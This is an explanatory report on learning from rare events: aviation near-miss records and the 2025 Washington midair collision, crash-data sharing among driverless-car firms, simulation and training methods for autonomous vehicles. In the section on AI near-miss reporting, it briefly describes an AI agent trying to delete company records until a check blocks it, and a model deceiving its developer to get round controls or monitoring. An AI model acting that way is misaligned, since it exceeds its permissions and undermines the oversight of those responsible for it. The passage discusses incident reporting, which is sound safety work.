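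Engineers can also use reports to decide what to look for in recordings. In 2024 the FAA described using language models to read accident and incident narratives and identify warning signs that ordinary flight data might contain. If several pilots mention confusion about a late runway change, for example, an analyst could search stored flights for late changes followed by an unstable approach. The matching flights would provide measurements missing from the reports, and the analyst could use the reports to label those flights. The FAA used language models because it usually lacks the money and staff to have experts read thousands of reports.

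Software can also group reports by words that tend to occur together. This can draw attention to a place no one had asked about, such as the Quiet Bridge and Tip Toe visual approaches to San Francisco.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on Reagan National's runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river. A helicopter flying over the eastern bank at the route's 200-foot altitude limit would have only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a jet on the normal approach to that runway.

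Several systems had been recording close encounters in the area for years. Homendy gives these averages:

| Record | What it counted | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports, 2020–2024 | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | 1.5 |
| Radar data, 2018–2025 | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an aeroplane | 5.6 |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems, 2023–2025 | Instructions to a pilot to climb or descend, for any traffic | 15 |
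| Radar data, 2018–2025 | Helicopters on the same routes within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| Automatic risk detection, 2021–2024 | Helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The largest count is 260 times the smallest, mostly because the records define a close encounter differently. The share of events that pilots reported therefore cannot be determined. It could be about one in four if only encounters within 500 feet count, or one in 260 by the widest definition. Many of the 390 probably seemed unremarkable to the crews involved.

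The people who could have used these records often did not have them. The Army took no part in the FAA's data-sharing programme, had no near-miss reports from the area in its own system, and did not monitor flight data from its helicopters. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) reports that 49 percent of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the altitude limits at least once. The airline could see its own cockpit alerts, but not the radar distances. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had been setting off alerts in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

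The FAA had access to far more reports. The automatic system produced 874 for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but the FAA's reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the reports as a near midair collision. If a helicopter pilot had accepted responsibility for keeping clear, an encounter could comply with the rules and still be dangerously close.

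A group of controllers at the airport had recognised the danger anyway. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, near the site of the later collision, they proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years and recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors did not adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules used that word only for places on the ground.

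FlightGlobal reports that Chris Rocheleau, then the FAA's acting head, partly blamed the volume of data, "tens of millions of pieces", and said the agency was turning to artificial intelligence to sift it. That could help where nobody has noticed a pattern. At Washington, however, controllers had found the right stretch of river without software, and the failure came after they told the FAA. A program that flagged the same place would have given the agency a finding it had already rejected.

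More alerts can make matters worse, because frequent false alarms can make people slower to respond to real ones. In the half hour before the collision, 18 of the airport controllers' transmissions had a conflict alarm in the background. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87 percent of such alarms are a nuisance.

### What the FAA changed

The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025 and stopped using certain runways during specified helicopter flights. The NTSB judged that this went further than it had asked. The FAA also began examining other places where helicopters and airliners share airspace, and it said in its *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025) that it was using machine learning and language modelling to scan incident reports for areas of risk.

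One early site was Las Vegas, where many sightseeing helicopters fly. Controllers there managed the helicopters more closely and warned pilots about other traffic more often. CNN (2025) quotes Rocheleau as saying that reports from collision-avoidance systems fell by 30 percent in three weeks. This is encouraging, but three weeks is short, and a place chosen for its high count may improve by chance. The fall also reflects the controllers' new procedures, so it does not measure how well the software finds hazards.

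In 2026 the FAA issued a nationwide notice restricting visual separation, which lets pilots keep clear of each other by sight. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told lawmakers that data analysis had revealed a "structural reliance" on visual separation (AIN, 2026). In June the agency announced AI models to identify places with more problems than normal (Werner, 2026, *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*).

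The NTSB asked the FAA to change its reporting system by defining close encounters objectively, publishing a database of them, and promptly notifying everyone involved in one. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) includes sections on close encounters and on notifying those involved. In September, the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations "unacceptable", according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026). It singled out the recommendation on cockpit displays of nearby traffic.

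A National Academies report in November found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to identify new hazards or to check whether its corrections worked. Ryan (2026) says in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* that lawmakers were still negotiating aviation safety legislation at that point.

### Why driverless-car companies keep their data

Airlines and controllers at least had shared systems for their reports, but driverless-car companies mostly keep records of crashes and near-crashes to themselves. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees who work with these records and found two main reasons why companies don't share them.

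Companies have two reasons not to share near-crash data. First, the data are expensive to prepare and contain information about the models and infrastructure the company used to find and correct its failures. Sharing them can be contentious even between teams in the same company. Second, the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. If one company has learned to handle an unusual junction and its rival hasn't, sharing the recordings would help the rival catch up.

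Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that a lack of incentive keeps companies from sharing more than a lack of tools does. Twelve interviews can reveal motives but not how common they are across the industry, and employees may not know why their executives decided against sharing. Still, the explanation fits what companies release. Public datasets consist mostly of everyday driving, and official crash forms contain text and general facts but not the detailed movement data an engineer would need. Waymo's collection of unusual scenes is a partial exception, although it is meant to present difficult situations, not to document the company's own failures.

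Aviation's practice of sharing near-miss reports may be hard for driverless car companies to copy, because their reports can expose weaknesses in their own products. A recording of a car entering a closed lane, for example, shows such a weakness to competitors and regulators. Reporting a confusing chart doesn't put an airline at a competitive disadvantage, since all airlines use the same airspace and don't compete on how well they read charts.

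The proposals in the study are meant to separate knowledge about the road from knowledge about the product. Companies could contribute dangerous situations to a shared simulator, giving the road layout and everyone's movements but leaving out how their own software responded. Universities could act as intermediaries, holding and preparing the data. Regulators could standardise safety assessments or require specific kinds of data, and public programmes could help pay for preparing the data.

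The shared simulator looks the most practical, because rivals need to know what situation occurred more than how the first company's system failed in it. But it would lose some information, since many failures begin with what the sensors recorded, such as glare on a sign, and a simplified scene may leave that out. Companies would also choose which situations to contribute, so a regulator would still need another way to learn about the failures they preferred to keep private.

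### Near-miss reporting for AI systems

Developers of general-purpose AI systems, such as language models, now face the same choices. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They distinguish two stages that come before near misses and harmful events. A hazard is a flaw in a system, and a situation is when that flaw is exposed. For example, an AI agent's excessive access to a company's files is a hazard. It would be a near miss if the agent tried to delete important records and a separate check blocked it.

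The designer of a reporting system must first decide what it is for. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, which a system meant for accountability may punish. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both purposes, and they suggest creating separate ones. ASRS, for example, is separate from the FAA's enforcement branch. The designer must also decide who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report arrives.

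Deciding who should report is harder for AI than for aviation. When a check blocks an agent, the company using the agent may have the only record, but the developer is the one who can retrain the model. Other industries deal with scattered knowledge by having many reporting channels. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of worker. Public databases of AI incidents lack industry participation and rely largely on volunteers and press reports, so they are unlikely to include a near miss that never reaches the press.

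Most legal reporting duties begin only when harm has occurred. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, defined as events that lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The blocked deletion would not meet that definition. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government. This can include an output that injured nobody, but the duty depends on the content, not on how close it came to causing harm.

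California goes further in two narrow areas. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Most of the listed incidents involve injury, death or other harm. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must detect the deception and judge that the risk is high enough, so an incident that its monitoring misses will go unreported.

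Since July 2026, the state's other rule has allowed police officers to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. A harmless incident, such as a car entering a closed lane, can therefore go on record, but only if an officer sees it.

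## Simulating events too rare or dangerous to record

Reports and recordings cover only events that have already happened. Engineers cannot send a child into the path of a moving car to record what happens, but they can simulate it. However, a realistic simulator produces rare events as seldom as real roads do. If engineers use a simulator that produces these events on demand, the results may include some that would never happen on a real road.

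### The cost of plain simulation

Suppose a driving system crashes in one short drive in a million. Estimating that rate with an error of 10 percent requires about 100 crashes, so engineers who simulate realistic traffic need about 100 million drives.

With only 100,000 drives, they would see no crash nine times out of ten and would then estimate the crash rate as zero. *Safe Start* (2026), a study of decisions under extreme risk, describes this as the basic problem of evaluating rare events. It reports that, in favourable cases, better methods need a number of runs that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the event's probability. A one-in-a-billion event then need not take many more runs than a one-in-a-million event.

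### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the event more frequent in the simulator and then corrects the answer. Let x stand for everything that varies in a run, such as where each vehicle starts and how it moves. Real traffic produces x with probability p(x), and the altered simulator produces it with probability q(x). The function 1(failure) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The real failure probability is the sum of p(x) over all the runs that fail, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

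p = Σ 1(failure) × p(x)

= Σ 1(failure) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

= E_q[1(failure) × p(x)/q(x)]

E_q is the average over runs of the altered simulator. Engineers therefore weight each failure by p(x)/q(x) and average over all the runs. The altered simulator must be able to produce every failure that can happen in real traffic, because weighting cannot correct for failures that the simulator never produces.

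Suppose the engineers raise the crash frequency from one in a million to 1 percent, making every kind of crash 10,000 times as common. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0001. In 10,000 runs they can expect about 100 crashes, so the estimated frequency is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, which equals the original one in a million. The error is again about 10 percent because the estimate is based on 100 crashes, but it took 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

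### Uneven weights

A simulator seldom makes all failures more frequent by the same factor. Suppose half of the real crashes follow a car cutting in, and half follow a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Engineers who think only of the cut-ins raise the frequency of those crashes to 1 percent and do not adjust the pedestrian crashes. Each cut-in crash then has a weight of 0.00005, and each pedestrian crash has a weight of about 1.

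In 10,000 runs, the engineers can expect 100 cut-in crashes but only 0.005 pedestrian crashes. In 99.5 percent of such studies, they see no pedestrian crash and estimate half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10 percent. In the rest, a single pedestrian crash makes the estimate about 100 times too high. The average over many studies would be correct, but that doesn't help engineers who run only one. Getting the real error down to 10 percent would take about 50 million runs, which would eliminate nearly all of the gain.

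The variance of the estimate can be infinite, as Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*. Their method restricts the altered distribution to keep the variance finite, but they warn that this alone does not make an estimate stable when the number of runs is fixed. The estimate in the pedestrian example has finite variance but is still nearly useless at 10,000 runs.

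Long runs make the problem worse, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision in it. If each altered decision raises the number of runs needed by 5 percent, altering three raises it by 16 percent. A 30-second drive with ten decisions a second has 300 decisions, and altering all of them would multiply the number of runs needed by more than two million.

In an early study, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a complete driving system on a simulated highway. Their program repeatedly ran simulations, picked out the most dangerous, and shifted the distribution it sampled from towards them. It produced rare events only 2 to 20 times as often as plain simulation.

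Engineers who only want to find failures do not need the weights. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulated scene, a vehicle cuts in while sensor errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. Both methods found failures, while plain simulation found none.

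### Dense deep reinforcement learning

A much larger gain came in 2023, when Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, found a way to alter very few decisions. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error, using a reward. Here the network controls the traffic around the car under test, not the car itself. The method has five steps:

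1. Recorded human driving supplies the natural behaviour. Every tenth of a second, each simulated vehicle picks one of 33 moves (31 accelerations and a lane change to either side) with the probabilities of real drivers.
2. At each moment, the program estimates the risk of a crash within a short time, such as one second. It removes the uneventful moments from the training data.
3. The program joins the remaining moments together. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and made the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and caused a collision. Removing the 28 uneventful steps in between connects the crash directly to the cut-in that made it possible.
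4. The network learns when the most dangerous nearby vehicle should make a hostile move, and with what probability. All the other vehicles drive naturally. Crashes with large weights reduce the network's reward, so training favours traffic that gives precise estimates.
5. Engineers test the car in this traffic and multiply each crash by its weight. If real drivers make a certain cut-in once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulated driver makes it once in ten, that decision contributes a factor of 1/1,000.

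In a preliminary experiment, the network's only task was to cause as many crashes as possible. It learned the task when the program discarded 99.3 percent of the moments, but a network trained on all the moments did not.

On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent took an average of 91,000 tests of 400 metres each, compared with 190 million in natural traffic, a speedup of about 2,100 times. The researchers checked the answer against 234 million tests they ran in natural traffic, and the weighted rates for each type of crash agreed within the precision of the estimates. On 25-kilometre trips, the speedup was about 940 times.

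Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic as in natural traffic. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have given the same precision, so the uneven weights increased the number of tests needed about tenfold.

Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, and estimated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. The often-quoted 100,000-fold acceleration comes from this comparison. It is less secure than the 2,100-fold gain because nobody can run 20 million track tests to check it. The other vehicles existed only in software, so the tests could not show whether the car's sensors would have detected real ones.

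The study varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or roadworks. Another limit is how the program decides which moves are dangerous. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), which uses the same kind of weighted traffic, multiplies how often real drivers make a move by the chance that it causes a crash. It estimates that chance with a model of a human driver in place of the tested car.

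If the tested car fails where a human would cope, for example because it misreads an unusual trailer, the program will not make that situation more frequent. Those failures would have weights near 1, like the pedestrian crashes above. Feng and colleagues' test of a second driving model is somewhat reassuring, because it gave an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster in the same traffic without any adjustment.

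### A different correction, for power grids

Electrical engineers face the same problem when they estimate the rate of rare grid outages. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) leaves the simulated conditions at their natural frequencies. It trains a low-compute classifier to predict outages and uses full simulations to correct the classifier's errors. The estimate is the classifier's average prediction over a large number of cases, plus the average difference between the simulated result and the prediction over a smaller number of cases.

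If the classifier predicts 90 percent of outages and raises no false alarms, only the missed 10 percent add noise. For an outage with a probability of one in a million, the number of full simulations needed falls from 100 million to 10 million. Importance sampling at its best can reduce the number far more, but this method's estimate is right on average however poor the classifier is. With only 10,000 full simulations, the missed outages would almost never appear, and the estimate would usually be 10 percent too low. Each false alarm adds as much noise as a missed outage.

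### Learning how real traffic behaves

All these estimates depend on how well the simulator's natural conditions match reality. If simulated drivers cut in front of other cars half as often as real drivers do, more runs will reduce the random error in the estimate but won't correct the bias.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, built from roadside sensor recordings. A neural network takes the recent movements of all the vehicles and predicts a range of next moves for each. The program picks one move per vehicle, advances the scene by 0.4 seconds and repeats. During training, a second network classifies movements as simulated or real, which pushes the first towards realistic driving.

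A roundabout simulator trained only on recorded traffic produced far too many crashes, because the recordings contain few dangerous moments to learn from. Researchers therefore added a network that corrects moves that would lead to a conflict. With a certain probability, the simulator skips the correction and lets the dangerous move go ahead. The final version had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

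The researchers tuned that probability to reproduce the recorded crash rate and mix of crash types, so the match does not show that the simulator can predict an unknown rate. Near misses provide better evidence. The simulated distances between vehicles and post-encroachment times in close encounters also resembled the real ones, and the researchers do not describe tuning the simulator to those. However, they had crash records for only one roundabout, and they note that people may drive differently around an automated car.

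### Replaying, altering and inventing events

Yan and colleagues' simulator moves rectangles on a map. A driving system that works from camera images needs simulated images, which a world model can generate. Many world models use diffusion. They start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the current camera image and the car's planned path, until a short video of the predicted future remains. A different planned path should give a different video.

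In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model that generates camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements its cars use. The company built it on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's model can therefore generate scenes that none of its cars has recorded.

Engineers can use such a model to replay an event. Waymo's model can convert ordinary dashcam footage into what the company's own sensors would have recorded, so engineers could use a stranger's video of a near miss as a test. The lidar measurements would be the model's estimates of a real event.

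Developers can alter a recorded event by moving a pedestrian, turning noon into night or sending the car along another path. Waymo suggests checking whether a car that gave way could have safely gone ahead. The model must then generate other people's reactions to something the car never did, and no recording exists to check them against.

Engineers can also simulate an invented event from a written description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Simulating an invented event can expose a failure, but nobody knows the event's probability, p(x), so engineers cannot weight the result to estimate a failure rate.

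A company that can simulate floods may still have cars that cannot handle them. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). A recall report published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026), states that as an interim remedy Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo's February announcement gives no measurements of how realistic the generated scenes are or how the cars performed in them.

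In their survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) caution that better-looking video does not necessarily lead to safer driving, and that errors can build up as a generated scene gets longer.

### Generated scenes with the crash missing

A world model can produce convincing video and still fail to show a collision that should happen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 real accidents. Each model received a camera image from half a second before the collision and the path the car then took. Vista generated the collision in 9 percent of the scenes and GEM in 12 percent. In many of the others, the car left its given path or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing, and in one of Vista's videos a van vanished.

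The study attributes this to survivorship bias. Recorded drives almost always end safely, so a model trained on them learns that dangerous moments do too. Some traffic models also lose dangerous behaviour by discarding whatever is unlikely. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compares its generator with a predictor that keeps only the six most likely behaviours and so underrepresents rare ones.

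To correct the bias, the researchers trained a new model on roughly equal shares of ordinary driving and dashcam videos of accidents. They also gave extra weight to the parts of each picture showing other road users. The new model generated the collision in 86 percent of the accident scenes. It had trained on other videos from the same accident collection, which probably helped.

It also generated more false collisions. On 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, the rate was 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of ordinary driving, no model exceeded 1 percent. But 100 clips are too few to rule out a rate of 3 percent, even for a model that generates no false collisions on them, and at that rate false collisions would far outnumber real ones in everyday driving.

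Six trials in which a dummy pedestrian crossed in front of a research van give some evidence from outside the collection. The researchers had each model generate one video of the van continuing and another of it braking, then used a scoring formula to choose between them. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model's videos led to braking at all 30 moments tested, and Vista's at nine. Before the dummy moved, the new model's videos led to unnecessary braking at three of 30 moments.

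Researchers can also add simulated bad driving to training data instead of real accidents. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) combined 88,000 clips from a driving simulator with about four million clips of real driving. In some of the simulator clips, a competent program drove the car, while in others the steering and speed were chosen at random. The researchers then measured how far the car in a generated video strayed from its intended path.

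The error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without the simulator clips and 0.86 with them. Real video scored 0.58 rather than zero because the measurement is imperfect. The simulator clips account for about a third of ReSim's improvement over Vista. This test used paths from normal driving. For dangerous paths, the researchers asked people to compare the videos, and ReSim's videos received the most votes for realism and for following the path.

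*SAFER* (2026) trains on other drivers' mistakes, their consequences, and an expert's notes on what the drivers should have done.

### Hazards that nobody could avoid

A program that looks for crashes can easily create unavoidable ones. *SafeGen* (2026) generates videos of hazards that leave less than half a second before a collision and would require braking at 15 to 20 metres per second squared to avoid. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) takes a rate of 8 as typical of hard braking.

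A car closing at 15 metres per second on an obstacle 7.5 metres away would need to brake at 15 metres per second squared from the first instant to avoid a collision by braking alone. A crash from that position is weak evidence about the driving software unless the car could have swerved or detected the danger earlier.

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, check whether simulated crashes could be avoided. Their program first searches for attacks, which are movements of another vehicle that would make a particular driving model crash. It then rejects the scene if it finds no path that clears the other vehicle by four metres after a reaction delay of one second. It rejected 15 percent of the attacks.

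A hazard can be avoidable and still be unlike anything a real driver would do. *SaFeR* (2026) limits the hostile vehicle to movements that are fairly likely under a model of ordinary traffic, and compares the vehicle's speeds and accelerations with recorded driving. The limit partly defeats the purpose of simulating rare events, because a drunk driver's movements are unlikely in ordinary traffic. Comparing speeds and accelerations is also a weak check on realism, since a car can run a red light at an ordinary speed.

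### Variety and coverage

Seyam and colleagues note that searching for the most dangerous attack tends to find the same failure repeatedly. They therefore divide the possible attacks into 25 groups by angle of approach and timing, and keep the attack in each group that comes closest to the car. The final collection takes one attack from each recorded scene. This makes the attacks more varied, but each one is still a vehicle heading for the car, and none involves debris or a closed lane.

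Published coverage measures often count the scenes where a hazard can occur, not the kinds of hazard. *RiskStage* (2026) defines coverage as the share of 150 recorded scenes in which a generator can produce at least one valid hazard. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) uses a similar measure and found that two methods that redirect vehicles already in the scene work in relatively few scenes, because they need a suitable vehicle to be present. But a generator that added the same cut-in to all 150 scenes would score 100 percent. The second study also measures the spread of collision speeds, which would reveal some of this repetition.

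Engineers also need to know how extreme a generated scene is. A one-second gap may be ordinary in dense traffic but alarming in light traffic. *How corner is a corner case?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranks each generated highway scene against the futures that could naturally follow from the same traffic. An engineer can request a scene at the 90th percentile of danger, for example, and the program generates one with a post-encroachment time small enough to match.

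The result was within five percentile points of the request in 1,422 of 1,440 cases. However, the ranking comes from a learned model of natural traffic, so the score measures agreement with that model and not directly with real roads. Five points is also a coarse tolerance for rare events. A one-in-a-million event lies at the 99.9999th percentile, where there is almost no recorded traffic to compare it with.

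## Training on crashes, near misses and other rare cases

To train a system on rare events they have recorded or simulated, engineers usually start by making those clips count for more.

### Repeating rare cases

Suppose a training set contains one million scenes, of which 300, or 0.03 percent, are unusual. Engineers can resample the data, which means showing the unusual scenes more often. To raise them to 10 percent of training, they must show each one about 370 times as often as an ordinary scene, because the odds of drawing an unusual scene have to rise from 3:9,997 to 1:9. Engineers can also reweight the data, which means showing every scene equally often but multiplying the loss on the unusual ones by 370. This has much the same effect on average.

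A model trained on this mix will overestimate how common unusual scenes are on real roads. Engineers can correct its estimates by dividing the odds by 370. For example, if the model gives a scene a 50 percent probability of being unusual, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:370, a probability of about 0.27 percent.

Without the correction, a car set to slow down when the estimated probability of an unusual scene reaches 50 percent actually slows down when the true probability is 0.27 percent. That threshold is right if missing an unusual scene is 370 times as bad as slowing for nothing. It might suit a gentle reduction in speed, but a car that made an emergency stop at such a low probability would endanger the people behind it.

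Tests on resampled data can understate how many of a model's alarms will be false. Suppose a model detects 95 percent of unusual scenes and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary ones. In a test with the training mix, 91 percent of its alarms are correct. In a million real scenes, it raises 285 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 3 percent are correct. Liu and Feng describe a similar trade-off in predicting other drivers' behaviour. Overestimating the chance of dangerous behaviour may make a car drive too cautiously, while underestimating it may make the car fail unexpectedly.

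Repetition also encourages memorisation. In each pass through the resampled data, each of the same 300 scenes appears 370 times, and training usually takes several passes. A large network may learn to recognise a particular lane closure by the billboard behind it. Engineers often crop, mirror or recolour the pictures to prevent this, but the altered copies still show the same 300 scenes.

In large networks, weighting training examples can lose its effect. An example's push on the network's raw score is its weight multiplied by its remaining error, which under the usual loss is 1 minus the probability given to the correct answer. An ordinary scene with a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.99 has a push of 0.01. An unusual scene with a weight of 370 has about the same push once its probability reaches 0.99997. A network large enough to fit every training scene can reach both probabilities,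 and after that neither scene changes it much.

The raw score is the logarithm of the odds, so a weight of 370 adds a fixed amount to it, about 5.9. As training continues and the scores grow, 5.9 becomes a smaller part of them. Stopping early or penalising large parameters preserves more of the weighting's effect, because it prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

Weighting did help in the air-traffic study described earlier, but there the extra weight was on altitudes, call signs and other details that occur in many different instructions.

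### What near misses add to crashes

A recorded crash shows a response that failed, but often doesn't show what would have worked. When a car brakes or swerves in time, the recording of the near miss includes a successful response to a dangerous situation. Near misses are also far more common than crashes.

A mix of outcomes is particularly useful in reinforcement learning, because the program learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 if the car escapes and 0 if it crashes, and the car escapes in a fraction q of its attempts at a scene. The variance of the reward is q(1 − q), which peaks at 0.25 when the car escapes half the time and is only about 0.01 when it escapes once in 100 attempts. If the car always escapes, or always crashes, as it does when a crash is unavoidable, the variance is zero and the program learns nothing from the scene.

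*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer-grained reward to produce scenes of intermediate difficulty. In its simulator, a network controls several vehicles that try to obstruct the car in training. The network gains reward for getting close to the car and blocking it, but loses reward in proportion to the force of any collision, which favors near misses over violent crashes. The researchers alternate between training this network and training the car, so the attacks become harder as the car improves.

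After more rounds of training, the car collided less often with the most practised attackers. The evidence is narrow because training and testing used the same simulator and the same straight stretch of road.

Some near misses are bad examples to copy. A car that drives into an empty lane closure and out again has avoided harm by luck, and training it to repeat the manoeuvre would reinforce the mistake. Engineers therefore need to separate successful recoveries from lucky escapes. One way is to rerun the scene in a simulator with a worker in the car's path. If the car does not stop, engineers should label the original recording as a failure.

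### The seesaw effect

Henry Liu, the Michigan engineer who proposed the curse of rarity with Feng, describes a recurring difficulty in correcting driving software that he calls the seesaw problem. Engineers find a problem and train the software on simulated variations of it, but later another side of the same problem appears, or "completely new problems that have never appeared before".

Training a car to brake earlier when another vehicle cuts in may also make it brake for vehicles that merely drift towards the lane marking, because the same parameters control its behaviour in many situations. If the training data contain only failures, nothing in them discourages this side effect.

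Suppose a car handles 990 of 1,000 dangerous scenes and crashes in the other ten. Retraining corrects eight of the ten but causes crashes in 1 percent of the scenes the car used to handle. The car now crashes in about twelve scenes, so it is slightly worse than before. As a car improves, there are fewer failures left to correct and more scenes it could stop handling after retraining. Adding near misses from the 990 scenes to the training data would help the car keep handling those scenes.

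University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Communications* that combined crash and near-miss data. In simulated testing, near misses were about 1,000 times as common as crashes. Liu says that training on both was more effective, and the university reports a 90 percent improvement in a vehicle's safety performance in tests at Mcity, its closed test track.

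The announcement does not define the measure of safety or the baseline, which makes the 90 percent hard to interpret. If it means 90 percent fewer crashes than before retraining, some of the gain may come from the crash data or from more training. If the comparison is with a car trained only on crashes, most of the gain is due to the near misses. A photo caption on the same page gives the figure as "up to 90%", which suggests that some results were lower.

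The announcement also does not include how much of the track test was virtual. In the group's 2023 tests at Mcity, the car was real but the surrounding vehicles existed only in software. The announcement gives no separate results for ordinary driving or for kinds of danger absent from training, although the seesaw effect makes both important. The group's code has been available since July 2024 as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"*, so other researchers can test the method on these points.

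### Rebuilding a model's own failures

*World Engine* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, gives much more detail about its tests. It applies post-training, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a large general dataset. The method has four steps:

1. **Find failures.** The researchers train a driving model to imitate human drivers, then check its planned path in every training scene against the recorded traffic. They keep the scenes in which the path hits something or leaves the road. A model trained on about 50,000 scenes failed in 5,340 of them.
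2. **Rebuild the scenes.** A program represents each scene as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded camera images. This technique is called 3D Gaussian splatting. The program can then draw the scene from positions the recording car never occupied, and can move other vehicles separately from the background.
3. **Vary the traffic.** A diffusion model generates new movements for the other road users, which can respond to the car. Engineers can steer it towards a particular event, such as a sudden cut-in, and make hundreds of versions of one scene.
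4. **Practise.** The driving model attempts the rebuilt scenes and receives rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time to collision, making progress and driving smoothly.

In the last step, training maximises the average of R − λD. R is the total reward, D measures how much the model's choices differ from those of the original model, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. A very large λ would prevent the model from learning much, while a very small one could let it get worse at ordinary driving. The researchers also mix recordings of real driving into the training.

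They tested the models on 288 difficult scenes from recordings they had not used for training. A model passed if it drove for four seconds without a collision or leaving the road. The table also shows a score for progress in those scenes and a score for the model's plans in ordinary scenes:

| Further training | Difficult scenes passed | Progress in difficult scenes | Plans in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
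| None | 73.66% | 46.71 | 85.64 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.63% | 51.02 | 87.69 |
| Recordings of difficult scenes | 73.35% | 51.86 | 88.51 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.20% | 32.49 | 82.61 |
| Practice without varied traffic | 77.96% | 56.74 | 88.53 |
| Practice with varied traffic (full method) | 88.89% | 47.66 | 88.95 |

The full method reduced the failure rate from about 26 percent to 11 percent, or from roughly 76 of the 288 scenes to 32. Training on recordings of difficult scenes raised the score for plans in such scenes from 47.14 to 59.20 but did not raise the pass rate. A likely reason is that a fixed recording cannot show the model the consequences of its own mistakes, a limitation that also affects imitation learning.

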